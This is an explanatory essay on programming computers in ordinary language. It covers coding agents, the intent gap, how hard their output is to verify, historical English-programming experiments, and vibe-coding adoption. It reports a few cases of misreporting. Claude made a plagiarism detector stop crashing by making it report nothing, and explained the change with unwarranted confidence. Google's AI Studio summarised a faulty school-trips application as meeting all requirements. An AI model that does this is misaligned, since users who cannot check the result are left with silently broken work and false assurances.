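# Instructing machines in ordinary language, and judging results one cannot check

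## What changes when words replace code

Natural-language instruction means telling a machine what to do in an ordinary human language such as English, with no fixed grammar. For most of the history of computing, anyone who wanted a machine to do something new had to write code or find somebody who could. *Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury et al., 2025) traces the wish to avoid this back to early computing, when business languages such as COBOL adopted English-like syntax so that more people could use them. Since 2025, people have often been able to get working software by describing it to an AI system in ordinary sentences. In "vibe coding", a practice named that year, they judge the software by using it and never read the code.

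### Code and the compiler

Code is instructions written in a formal language, in which every statement has one defined effect. A processor can execute only machine code, which is a sequence of numbers that stand for tiny operations such as adding two values or copying one into memory. Hardly anyone writes machine code directly. Programmers write in a more readable language such as C or Fortran, and a program called a compiler translates their text into machine code.

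A compiler can rearrange a loop to make it run faster, or pick which of the processor's storage slots holds a number, but it must not change what the program computes. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay from the software security firm Trail of Bits, calls this semantic preservation. A programmer who writes x + y gets an addition, and a compiler that produced anything else would have a bug. The guarantee doesn't cover everything, including timing. Most languages give a programmer no way to require that a calculation take the same time whatever the input, which matters in cryptography because an attacker can work out a password from small differences in timing. But the guarantee is reliable enough for results that programmers almost never read what a compiler produces.

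duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* reproduces a passage in which the software writer Martin Fowler recalls that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs every time. Because such bugs are repeatable, a programmer can track them down and correct the code.

### Language models and coding agents

A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces text, including code, in reply to a request. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how it works. Given some text, the model computes, for every token (a word or a piece of one), the probability that it comes next. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result, repeating this until the reply is complete. The prompt is the instructions the user typed, and the context is everything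 the model receives, including the prompt. The model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, do not change during use, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless someone puts it back into the context.

When a language model responds to a request for a sorted list with code that sorts, it does so because training made such code a probable continuation of the request. The process uses no table that defines the effect of each request.

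A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent combines the model with an ordinary program, the harness, which carries out the actions specified in the model's text. This lets the agent edit files, run commands, read the results and continue until it reports that a task is done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that explains a software project to newcomers.

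The harness begins by assembling the context: standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, the folders it may write to, any notes the user keeps for the project, and the user's one-line request. The context does not yet include the README, so the model's first useful output is a command to print that file. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, appends the printed text to the context and sends it all back to the model. The next output may be an edit to a file, or a command that runs the program or its tests. The harness carries it out and appends the result, including any error messages, which the model can use to correct its code. A single request can set off hundreds of these rounds. When the context grows too long for the model to process, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute and continues.

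The loop ends and control returns to the user when the model produces a message instead of another command. In Bolin's example, the message is a report that the diagram is now there. Nothing in the loop requires the report to be true. If the user complains, as Bolin's imaginary user does on finding the bike shed missing from the diagram, a new round starts with the entire conversation attached.

### Two differences from a compiler

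Compiling a file twice produces the same program, but making the same request of a language model twice may well produce two different ones, since a random draw picks each token. Always taking the most probable token, a setting known as temperature zero, removes the random draw, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 gives 0.1. A provider's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. A tiny numerical difference can change which token is chosen, and everything after it follows from the changed text. Some recent models do not let users lower the temperature at all.

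Coding agents given the same specification can write very different programs that work about equally well. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had agents build the same application 90 times, each time from one detailed specification of what the program should do, not how it should do it. The application was a shared board where a team posts notes about a finished project. Seven of the runs used the same earlier Anthropic model with identical settings. They produced between 10 and 17 source files and between 792 and 1,319 lines of code, and the lines for visual styling ranged from 41 to 626. All seven scored between 38 and 42 out of 42 for function, with some credit for faults that the agent fixed after being told the symptom. On a newer model, a setting for longer reasoning brought all six repeated runs to 42, though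 their code still differed.

Mehta graded only one application, so the exact spread applies only to that task. The distinction between differing text and differing behaviour applies more generally. Two programs can be written differently yet meet the same requirement and behave alike in every way that matters, as *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) points out, and then a user has no reason to mind. Sometimes the behaviour varies too. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) credits Ouyang and colleagues with the first systematic study of this variation, in which repeated queries to ChatGPT gave code that varied in correctness as well as in style.

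The other difference is that a language model fills in whatever the request leaves open, which would be true even if every model gave identical output every time. "Add error handling to this function" could mean checking the inputs, catching failures as they happen, returning error codes or writing a log, and Trail of Bits notes that a model may choose differently each time. Careful writing leaves fewer of these gaps but does not remove them all. Mehta's specification asked for storage in SQLite, a common database, and the agents had to choose a software module for it. Some picked one that would not compile in the stripped-down container meant to run the application, while others picked a version that avoided the problem. Packaging for that container failed at the first attempt in 40 of the 90 runs, and this module was one of the recurring causes. Someone who read the specification without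 knowing about the two modules would not have noticed that it left this choice open.

People also leave things out because they expect any listener to supply them. In an example from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), someone who says "turn on Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may still want emergency calls to get through. Models do not reliably supply what is missing, and *TestJack* (2026) suggests reasons other than failing to notice the omission: training based on passing tests does not reward behaviour that no test covers, and harnesses often include instructions to change as little as possible. The resulting difference between what a user means and what the program does is called the intent gap.

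Trail of Bits gives a stronger example, using a request that looks unambiguous. When asked to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to a number, three leading models of late 2025 gave the same obvious answer. But C's whole numbers have a maximum, beyond which the language does not define what happens, while Python's grow without limit. The example is a little unfair to the models, since the two functions agree on every input for which the C version has a defined result. Still, it shows that even a request to translate code leaves open what the original programmer wanted to happen when the result exceeds C's maximum.

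What it would take to leave nothing open is clearest in an experimental language by Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*. Its users write only conditions on the result, and a model writes the code. To ask for the largest number in a list, one states that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. Drop the former condition and a million is an acceptable answer for a list of small numbers; drop the latter and any member of the list will do. Djinnlang therefore refuses a set of conditions until the model has produced a machine-checked proof that they allow only one output. In symbols, where q(x, o) says that output o meets the conditions for a permitted input x:

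q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) together imply o₁ = o₂.

With that proof, and another that the code meets the conditions, users can ignore the model's code almost as they ignore a compiler's output, though how fast the code runs still depends on the model. But this requires them to write in a formal language again.

### When checking is easier than producing

People who instruct machines in plain words have no such proof, so they must judge the results, which often takes far less work than producing them. A sudoku, for example, is a partly filled nine-by-nine grid to be completed so that no row, column or three-by-three box repeats a digit. With 50 cells empty, there are 9⁵⁰ ways to fill them, a 48-digit number. A good solver rules out nearly all of these without trying them, but it still has to search, which a checker does not. Henniger and colleagues write a checker in a few lines. It tests that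 every cell holds a digit from 1 to 9, that the given digits are unchanged, and that no two cells sharing a row, column or box match. Even a clumsy version of the last test goes through only 81 × 81 = 6,561 pairs, which takes a computer no noticeable time.

Anyone who can check an answer can also, in a sense, produce one, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the whole asymmetry between producing and checking to the work this search takes. Whether there is always a way around the search is the P versus NP question of theoretical computer science.

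Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. That is true of the parts a visitor sees, but one of the programs in Mehta's experiment lost its data when it restarted, and nobody would discover that by clicking through the pages.

Checking an answer can also take as much work as producing it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and Wei says the same of some data-processing programs, where following another person's code takes as long as writing one's own. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) partly explains this. When a question has many right answers, a producer needs to find only one, but a checker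 still has to distinguish right answers from nearly right ones.

Experiments on language models also show this unevenness. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models marked their own solutions to hard mathematics problems step by step, and their marks were compared with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, a model marked a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The comparison somewhat favours marking, because a yes-or-no mark can be right by luck and a step in a proof hardly can. The advantage of checking is less dependable for plain facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which likens checking to recognising a name and producing to recalling it, cites one earlier test on factual questions that found no gap and other work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

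### Three ways of being unable to check

Someone who says "I can't check this" may mean that the output is too long to go through, even if they could understand every line. In Mehta's simplest set-up with the newer model, a typical run added about 2,200 lines of code in nine minutes of model time, or roughly four lines a second, which is too fast for a reader to keep up with.

Users may be unable to check a result because they lack the expertise. A developer who suspected that somebody had copied their code ran Vendetect, a plagiarism detector from Trail of Bits, and it crashed. The developer asked the model Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function, rewrote it and submitted the change with a long and confident explanation. The crash stopped. The tool's author, reviewing the change, at first found the explanation plausible, then noticed that the detector now reported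 nothing. Someone who did not know the tool could easily have taken the empty report to mean that no code had been copied. The author ran the tests, went back to the old code and traced the crash to two files in the developer's project whose names differed only in capitalisation.

Or it may mean that nobody yet knows the answer. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

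These problems have different remedies. More time or better tools help when a result is too long to check, and a specialist can make up for missing expertise, but no one can judge the diet until the evidence comes in. One problem can also turn into another. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study with 27 participants, found that people who built software with coding agents understood the resulting code less well. A programmer who skips reading the code for lack of time may later no longer know enough to read it.

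### The two questions

Two questions remain. The first is whether words will replace code, and for which kinds of work. The second is how people can judge a result they lack the skill to check or the time to read.

The more machines can do from instructions in ordinary language, the more pressing it becomes to judge their results. People who write a program by hand check it to some degree, because they have to think about each line at least once. When a machine writes the code, checking becomes a separate job that somebody has to choose to do. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes how the human has gone from author to supervisor and, in much vibe coding, to mere consumer, while code arrives faster than people can review it. Natural language also opens programming to people who cannot read code. As they become able to get more by asking, more programs will have owners who can judge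 them only by using them.

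## Choosing between words and code: what earlier attempts showed

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, several groups built systems that took instructions in English or something close to it, and some tested them on people. Much of what went wrong came from what people wrote and how they found out about mistakes, so the results still bear on the choice between words and code, even though the software was primitive compared with a language model.

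### English words with a compiler behind them

Grace Hopper supervised the department that wrote programming tools for UNIVAC, an early commercial computer. In *Keynote Address* (1978), Hopper recalled that engineers and business customers needed different things. Engineers already shared a notation, so anyone in Berlin or Tokyo who saw SIN knew it meant sine. People who ran payrolls had no shared notation, and few were used to symbols. Her group wrote down what people were doing in more than 500 data-processing programs and ended up with about 30 verbs that seemed to cover the work.

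In December 1953 Hopper's group proposed two languages, mathematical notation for mathematical programs and English statements for data processing, with a compiler for each. Management refused, saying that computers couldn't understand English words. Hopper replied that she never expected a computer to understand anything, only to compare patterns of bits. She made a formal proposal in January 1955. Nobody believed in it, so her group built a trial compiler that could take at most 20 statements.

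The sample program they showed to management matched an inventory file against a price file. One line reads "COMPARE PRODUCT #A WITH PRODUCT #B", and the next begins "IF GREATER, GO TO OPERATION 10". A clerk could read this and guess its purpose, but checking it is harder. The match works only if both files are sorted by product number, a requirement that appears nowhere in the program, and a reader has to trace the jumps between numbered operations to see what happens to an item with no price.

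Hopper's group then ran the program again with French words in place of the English ones, and once more with German. This alarmed the managers, who thought it obvious that a "respectable American computer, built in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania" could not understand French or German. The group spent four months assuring them that it would use only English. The change of language made no difference to the compiler, which picked out the verb and jumped to a routine for sentences with that verb. To do this quickly, it used only the verb's first and third letters, so no two verbs could share both. "Display" and "divide" caused trouble because their first two letters are the same. Any other string of letters would have worked as well, and Hopper concluded that the language, which the sales department named FLOW-MATIC, "was never anything but a code".

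FLOW-MATIC was therefore as exact as any other code, and its users still had to learn which sentences it allowed. It became one of the main sources of COBOL, the business language with English-like syntax, and programmers used it to write the first COBOL compiler. Although COBOL used familiar words, different manufacturers' compilers interpreted the same statements differently. In the late 1960s the Navy called Hopper back to deal with this, and the work produced a set of test programs that checked each compiler against the standard.

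### The case for English in 1966

Sammet (1966), in *The use of English as a programming language*, made a "personal plea" for programming in English or any other native language. COBOL had English vocabulary but did not allow this. Frederick Thompson pointed out the same year that it accepts only a small number of sentence patterns.

Thompson (1966), in *English for the Computer*, set out the theory behind DEACON, an experimental system meant to accept far more of the forms people actually use. He began with the computer's memory. A programmer decides which kinds of structure the data may take, and each word that refers to something, such as "house" or "red", has a value stored in one of those structures. Every rule of grammar has a partner, an interpretation rule, which operates on the values. If a grammar rule joins phrases whose values are X₁ to Xₙ, the value of the longer phrase is

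Y = ψ(X₁, …, Xₙ),

where ψ is the partner rule. Suppose the memory holds a list of alumni and a list of Italians. The rule that joins "Italian" to "alumni" could have as its partner an operation that keeps only the people on both lists. The meaning of a whole sentence is then the effect on memory of carrying out all the partner rules in the order the grammar gives.

Thompson argued that English "essentially becomes a formal language" once its subject matter is limited to a few precisely structured kinds of data. This limit excluded sentences about language itself and reports of what people say or believe, such as "John believes Mary lies", but he thought they were little loss for instructing a computer. Many of the remaining sentences were grammatically ambiguous, but often the different analyses led to the same result, or all but one led to nothing, and the user could settle the other cases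 in conversation with the machine. A language model accepts requests on any subject, but it doesn't give a sentence a defined meaning, as Thompson's DEACON system did.

Thompson preferred an unambiguous algebraic language when a single program would make many calculations and speed and precision mattered most. He thought English suited people who were still unclear about their problem, and managers or military staff who needed an immediate answer from their data.

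Halpern (1967), in the *IEEE Spectrum* article *Foundations of the case for natural-language programming*, doubted that notation modelled on mathematics would solve any pressing problem in practical programming, but he also criticised supporters of English. H. J. Gawlik, who designed the language MIRFAC from standard mathematical notation and plain English, said that people who understood a problem but knew nothing of programming could check a MIRFAC program for correctness. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who favoured formal notation, rejected this, but also wanted languages that would give programmers confidence in their programs. Halpern argued that both men were promising too much. Many compilers already caught all formal errors, which break the rules of the language, on the first run. A substantive error leaves a valid program that does not solve the problem, either because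 it doesn't express what the programmer intended or because the intention was wrong. Halpern had seen programmers reread their work for hours and repeatedly miss an error they would later call obvious, because each rereading repeated the same lapse of thought. A colleague could help only by working out the whole program independently.

Halpern went too far in concluding that no choice of language helps much with substantive errors. Djinnlang, described earlier, rejects conditions that allow more than one output, which exposes one kind of substantive error, a forgotten condition. His objection to Gawlik is stronger. Someone can understand every word of the English price-matching program without noticing that it depends on sorted files.

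### Dijkstra's argument against it

The best-known attack on programming in natural language is Dijkstra's short manuscript EWD667, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). People had long complained that computers follow instructions to the letter, even when a moment's thought would reveal an obvious mistake. Some proposed machines that took instructions in a person's native language, to shift some of the burden from the person to the machine. Dijkstra thought this made sense only if formal notation was the source of the difficulty, and he denied that it was.

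He starts by arguing that an interface between two parties adds to their work as well as dividing it, because they have to communicate across it. Changing the interface can increase the work on both sides, sometimes drastically, so a machine that does more doesn't necessarily leave its user with less to do.

Dijkstra's next premise is that formal notation helps people think. A step in a formal text is legitimate if it satisfies a few simple rules, and those rules exclude "all sorts of nonsense" that people can hardly avoid in their native tongues. He thought mathematics had stalled among the Greeks because they worked in words and pictures, and that it advanced again once Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz supplied symbols, which let schoolchildren do what had once taken genius. This account is sweeping, and it concerns people who do the calculating themselves. It does not show that someone who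 asks another person or a machine for a calculation also needs the symbols.

Dijkstra wrote that the "naturalness" of native languages comes down to the ease of making statements whose nonsense is not obvious. He guessed that if people had only ever been able to instruct computers in their native languages, computer science would have consisted mainly of attempts to get from ordinary language to a sufficiently well-defined formal system, and that this might have taken a few thousand years. He ended with what he called a gut feeling that machines programmed in native languages would be as hard to make as to use.

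Dijkstra offered no measurements. Within a few years, others had some.

### What people leave out of instructions

Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, asked 14 college students with no computer experience to imagine they were file clerks at a company with three files, on pay, personal details and jobs. The pay and personal files were in alphabetical order, but the job file was ordered by employee number, so a clerk who knew only a name had to look up the number in the personal file before finding the person's job. For each of six requests, the students typed step-by-step instructions that someone else, such as a new clerk, could follow. Miller then added up the necessary actions that the 14 students had left out.

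| Request | Omitted actions |
|---|---|
| List photographers rated superior | 1 |
| List people over 50 who earn more than $8 an hour | 1 |
| List people aged 64 or more with at least 20 years' experience | 13 |
| List technicians earning $6 an hour or more, and unmarried people earning less than $6 | 54 |
| List everyone's wages for the last pay period | 17 |
| Enter a new employee in the files | 16 |

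The technician request needed all three files, and the students left out an average of nearly four actions each. They often omitted the steps for getting from the pay file to the job file or back. In the wages task, some never told the clerk to multiply hours by hourly pay. Miller thought the students may have known what to do but found parts of it too obvious to write down, or may not have worked out a full solution, but he could not tell which from his data. He also had no comparison group writing code, though a programmer who left out the multiplication would still have had to specify where the wages came from.

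The instructions also differed from code in form. No student wrote an unconditional jump or said what to do when a test failed, whereas Hopper's short sample program does both. Miller showed about two dozen other people one instruction to check whether a person was over 50 and another to write the name on a list, then asked what they would do if the person was younger. Almost all said that of course they would go on to the next person, although this wasn't in the instructions. Of the students' references to data, 42% made sense only with information from outside the step where they appeared.

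Miller's example of packing Christmas decorations shows how the usual order of an English instruction can mislead a machine. In his program, the tests for colour, size and breakage come before the command to pack. The English version first gives the instruction to pack large red decorations twelve to a box, then how many boxes to fill and when to stop, and only then the warning to "be sure to pack only the unbroken ones". A machine that carried out each sentence as it arrived would already have packed the broken ones.

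Miller named style, meaning that depends on context, and shared knowledge of the world as the three great obstacles to programming in English. They hinder language models much less, because the models read the whole request before replying and have learned from their training text what people usually mean. A user today would also rarely write the clerk's procedure. A model given the files and the one-sentence request can infer that it needs the employee number, so most of the omissions Miller counted would no longer matter.

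However, the requests themselves have gaps. To find people with at least 20 years' experience, the clerk can go only by the year the company hired each person. Someone who joined last year after 30 years in the same trade would not appear on the list. The manager may want that, but the clerk cannot tell from the request or the files, and a list without these people would look complete.

### Watching each result

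In *Toward Natural Language Computation* (1980), Alan Biermann and Bruce Ballard described the Natural Language Computer (NLC), which dealt with such misunderstandings by showing users the result of every sentence. It worked on tables of numbers. Users had to begin each sentence with a command verb and refer only to things on the screen and simple operations on them. They could talk about rows, columns and entries, but not about airline seats or reservations. After each command, the system updated the table and put an asterisk beside every number it had changed.

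Their example shows why this helps. A table has the rows 1, 4, −7; 2, 3, 1; and 4, 2, 2, and the user types "Add each column in testmat to column 1 in ans". Someone might expect column 1 of the answer to contain the total of each column: 7, 9 and −4. NLC instead added the columns to one another entry by entry, and the screen showed the row totals, −2, 6 and 8. Both readings are reasonable. A user who wanted column totals could see within seconds that the result was not what they meant, and rephrase.

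Biermann and Ballard also answered the complaints that English is vague and wordy. "Square the sixth positive entry in matrix M" is clear, and shorter than the loops and tests that most programming languages of the time needed to do the same thing. They conceded that a complicated arithmetic formula is long and unreadable in English, and proposed letting users type the formula instead.

*Interactive Natural Language Problem Solving*, by Biermann, Rodman and colleagues, reports a test in which 23 people used NLC to solve problems like those in a first programming course. NLC processed 81% of their sentences correctly. Users were quite satisfied despite the errors, which they could easily undo with a "backup" command. The figure is for sentences rather than finished problems, and nobody in the test wrote ordinary code for comparison. The method also works only if users can see everything that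 matters. They would not have noticed, for example, that a program lost its data on restarting, as one did in Mehta's experiment.

### English against SQL

Matthias Jarke, Jon Turner and colleagues at New York University directly compared English with a formal language on real work in *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (1983). They trained eight people with a little computing experience to query a database of the business school's graduates and donors, using both an English question-answering system called NLS and SQL, the formal language still used for most such databases. One group began with NLS and the other with SQL, and they swapped after about six weeks. School staff gave the participants requests, and they typed as many queries as they needed to find the answer. In all, they worked on 87 tasks and submitted 1,081 queries.

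| | NLS (English) | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved essentially correctly | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| In the first period | 4.8% | 39.1% |
| In the second period | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Queries per task | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Words and symbols per query | 10.6 | 34.2 |
| Minutes per task | 120 | 108 |

The second period gives the fairer comparison, because NLS had bugs that the researchers fixed only near the end of the first. SQL still did better. About a quarter of the NLS tasks could be answered only in part, against about a sixth of the SQL tasks, but when Jarke and colleagues counted only the tasks that each language could fully solve, SQL still led by 52.4% to 23.6%. NLS users typed less even counting their extra queries, roughly 165 words and symbols per task against 342, but this did not save them time.

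All eight people preferred SQL. They found it predictable, whereas a small rewording of an English question that had worked might fail. When NLS rejected a question, it gave almost no clue which part had caused the problem, so people tended to start again with a different wording. With SQL they could look for the mistake, so they were more likely to try the same query again. But users often found complicated queries easier to express in NLS, and it did better on 5 of the 28 requests that people attempted in both languages, typically those that could be split into several simple, independent questions.

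The experiment was small, and people worked on printing terminals over noisy telephone lines. A single person accounted for more than half of the few successes with NLS. Half the SQL tasks failed too, even in the better period. NLS was a prototype, and the researchers could not tell which of its weaknesses came from using English and which from this particular system. In one of their earlier laboratory tests, done with pencil and paper, the two languages had come out about equal. The field result mainly shows what happens when users cannot tell why a system failed and have to keep guessing at another wording.

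A language model would remove many of these failures. It can accept almost any wording, write the SQL itself and repair it after an error message. But an error message appears only when the database rejects a query. One request in the study was for alumni in California whose last names began with S. The database also held about 5,000 donors who had never graduated, so the SQL solution included a condition that kept only alumni. Without that condition, the query would still run and return a plausible list, but the list could include donors who were not alumni. In a silent failure like this, a program runs and looks right but does something the user did not want. Most of the NLS users' failures, by contrast, were visible to them.

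### Which of Dijkstra's premises still hold

The old systems support Dijkstra's claim that a change of interface can add work. FLOW-MATIC users had to learn its verbs, and NLS users needed more attempts and got fewer answers. Language models have removed much of this work. As *FASTRIC* (2025) recounts, earlier systems restricted English to forms that a machine could parse, while language models can interpret it without those limits. Building the models took enormous effort, as Dijkstra expected, but their developers did that work, and he was wrong to think that such machines would be as hard to use as to make.

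Users still have to work with the model to establish what they mean. *FASTRIC* cites a 2024 test in which leading models' accuracy at following instructions fell from 87.7% in the first turn of a conversation to 70.7% in the third, as instructions accumulated. Those models are now old, and newer ones may lose less accuracy. Still, each correction gives the model more to take into account, and the user has to check that it still follows the earlier instructions.

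The history Dijkstra imagined, in which people had only their native languages, did not come about, because language models were built on top of the formal systems he valued. His point that formal rules exclude nonsense still holds, and coding agents depend on it whenever they repair code after an error message. But the rules apply only to the code, so they can catch a misspelt column name without settling whether the 20 years' experience in a request includes time with another employer.

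His remaining remark, about nonsense that isn't obvious, is the one that still applies most to language models. A model may notice a contradiction or ask a question, which makes it much closer than a compiler to the sensible machinery people were hoping for. But it may also choose an interpretation and continue. The better it is at making sense of a confused request, the less likely the user is to discover the confusion, because the result is a working program whether or not the request was confused.

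### When notation earns its cost

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, give a mathematical account of when each kind of language is more economical. They assume that a user has one output in mind, Y, but would accept others. The specificity of the task, written σ, is the least information about Y, measured in bits, that a result must carry to be acceptable. A poem on any subject has low specificity, and an exact copy of a picture has the highest possible. The length of a description in natural language is at least

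L(natural) ≥ σ + Δ,

where Δ is the cost of describing a narrow subject in a language designed for every subject. A formal description spells out Y completely, however much of it the user cares about, so its average length is

L(formal) = H(Y) + R,

where H(Y) is the information needed to pick out Y and R is the notation's own redundancy. Natural language must therefore be longer once σ exceeds H(Y) + R − Δ. Since σ can never be more than H(Y), this can happen only if the notation wastes less than natural language does, that is, if R is smaller than Δ.

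Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely designs, so picking out one takes 10 bits. Let Δ be 4 bits and R be 2, so that notation always takes 12. If the user would accept half of the designs, σ is 1 and English may need as few as 5 bits. If only one design will do, σ is 10 and English needs at least 14. The minimum for English equals notation's 12 bits when the user would accept exactly four designs.

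The theorem explains why people use words for a rough idea and coordinates for an exact one. But length is the only drawback it counts, and in the alumni study SQL took about twice as many words and symbols and still produced more correct answers. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to learn a notation. Someone who doesn't know SQL cannot choose it for one question, however exact. Learning it may well be worthwhile for someone who will ask similar questions every week, even if a model writes the queries, because they can then check whether the condition on alumni is there.

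These results suggest using words when many outcomes would be acceptable, or when a mistake will show as soon as the result appears and is easy to undo. NLC's users had visible results and an undo command. Notation is worth the effort when only one outcome is right, when the program will run many times without anyone watching, or when a wrong answer would look the same as a right one. Hopper's 1953 proposal also suggests considering whether the field already has a notation that everyone involved can read. Engineers had one, and she saw no reason to make them write formulas in English.

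Pointing can also replace some notation. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) compared programming by language alone, by acting directly on objects on the screen, and by both together. Participants using language alone worked with GitHub Copilot and GPT-5, a leading model when the sessions began in August 2025. They completed fewer tasks and took longer than in either of the other conditions. According to the paper, newer coding agents would probably narrow the gap. Even so, a user can identify a column by clicking on it instead of describing it.

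People can also mix words and notation within one request. For the California list, NLS accepted a question asking for alumni "whose last name is like S%". The question is in ordinary English except for the percent sign, SQL's symbol for any further letters, which specifies exactly which names should match.

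## How far people now program in words

By late 2026, many professional programmers do nearly all their work by describing what they want in words and having a coding agent write the code. This includes the precise work for which the older experiments favoured notation. Many people who cannot read code also build software this way. Adoption figures often mix the two groups, although the professionals can still read the code.

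### Karpathy's three descriptions

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, posted that "English is the hot new programming language". In February 2025 he coined the term "vibe coding" for a way of working in which one would "forget that the code even exists". *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that he pasted error messages back to the model without comment, which usually fixed the error. When it didn't, he worked around the problem or asked for random changes until it went away. He said that this "mostly works", and that the code grew beyond his usual comprehension.

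By early 2026 Andrej Karpathy was "mostly programming in English now", according to a post quoted in Crnjanski's *Andrej Karpathy Admits Software Development Has Changed for Good*. The switch had taken a few weeks, and he called it the biggest change to his workflow in two decades of programming. He also admitted that it "hurts the ego a bit". But he described himself as telling the model "what code to write", so he had not forgotten that the code exists. Someone who has particular code in mind can notice when the model writes something else.

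Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) note in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* that some definitions of "vibe coding" cover any programming guided by AI, while others require that nobody reviews the code. Only the narrower definition fits Karpathy's original post.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's products in May. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* traces the figure to a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, and corrects a widely shared post that had misreported it as a share of engineers. Some engineers have stopped writing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes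 80% of its own code* mentions one who had not written a line in five months.

Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval. The share had been 25% in 2024 and, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), 50% in autumn 2025. Microsoft's last comparable figure is from April 2025, when its chief executive put the share at 20% to 30% in some projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. At Spotify, which doesn't build leading models, the co-chief executive said in February 2026 that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December. *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) describes how they can request a fix by phone on the way to work and merge it before they arrive.

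Elsewhere the share is probably lower, but nobody has measured it for the whole industry. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. According to EconoTimes, they estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. In March of that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months, which the survey suggests was much too early.

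Amplifying (2026) relies on markers that agents leave on pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) instead of on people's estimates. In late November 2026, Claude Code's marker was on 16.9% of a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests. It appeared on 1.9 million pull requests in one week, compared with 18,800 a week the previous December. These counts are minimums, because one common way of merging a change removes the marker.

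A high share of AI-written code does not show how much more work gets done. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that the share depends on what one counts, such as throwaway scripts, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a gain in speed. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder calls the real productivity gain unclear. Agents can easily write more code than a job needs, and in Mehta's experiment the amount varied widely between runs with identical settings. Accepted changes are a somewhat better measure, and Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported a 67% rise per engineer per day in January 2026.

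Writing code is also different from deciding what to do. In September 2026, when Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People also give coding agents work that isn't programming. Of the Claude Code sessions Anthropic analyzed, 13% mainly produced analysis or prose, and another 17% operated software.

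### A teacher's school-trips application

No comparable figures exist for people who cannot read code. Replit, whose product builds applications from descriptions, has more than 40 million users, and its chief executive said in 2025 that 75% of its customers never write a line of code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite both figures. Some of these customers may be professionals who can write code but no longer do.

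One such user is Cristina Mancas, who teaches primary school in Bucharest and has no background in software development. Whenever she needed an application, the computer scientist Christian Mancas built it for her. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes what happened when she instead asked Google's AI Studio for an application to manage school trips.

The request, in Romanian, was several hundred words long. Its requirements included classes of 10 to 27 students, a minimum enrolment age of six, class trips open only to members of that class, and a dark navy blue menu. The teacher wrote most of the request, and her co-author added four technical passages. One required "referential integrity", which prevents a record from referring to something that doesn't exist. For example, a student can't be enrolled in a class that nobody has entered.

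AI Studio produced the application in about seven minutes. It was in excellent Romanian and came with plausible sample schools and students. It rejected duplicate students and offered only members of the right class for each trip. According to the accompanying summary, the application met all the requirements.

The two authors then spent more than 24 hours testing it. As requested, the calendar did not offer birth dates before 2013, but anyone could get round this by typing a date, even one in the future. A query meant to list students who had not paid listed everyone who had signed up for a trip. In the table of trip totals, an extra column of identification numbers had no heading, so every heading stood over the wrong figures. The authors had asked for a Microsoft Access program but got a web application that imitated one, which they could not download.

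Other faults came from rules the request left out. A class that started in 2025 could go on a trip in 2030, or in the year 1. The application also accepted two identical trips by the same class on the same day. The authors had left out a rule against this to see whether AI Studio would supply it.

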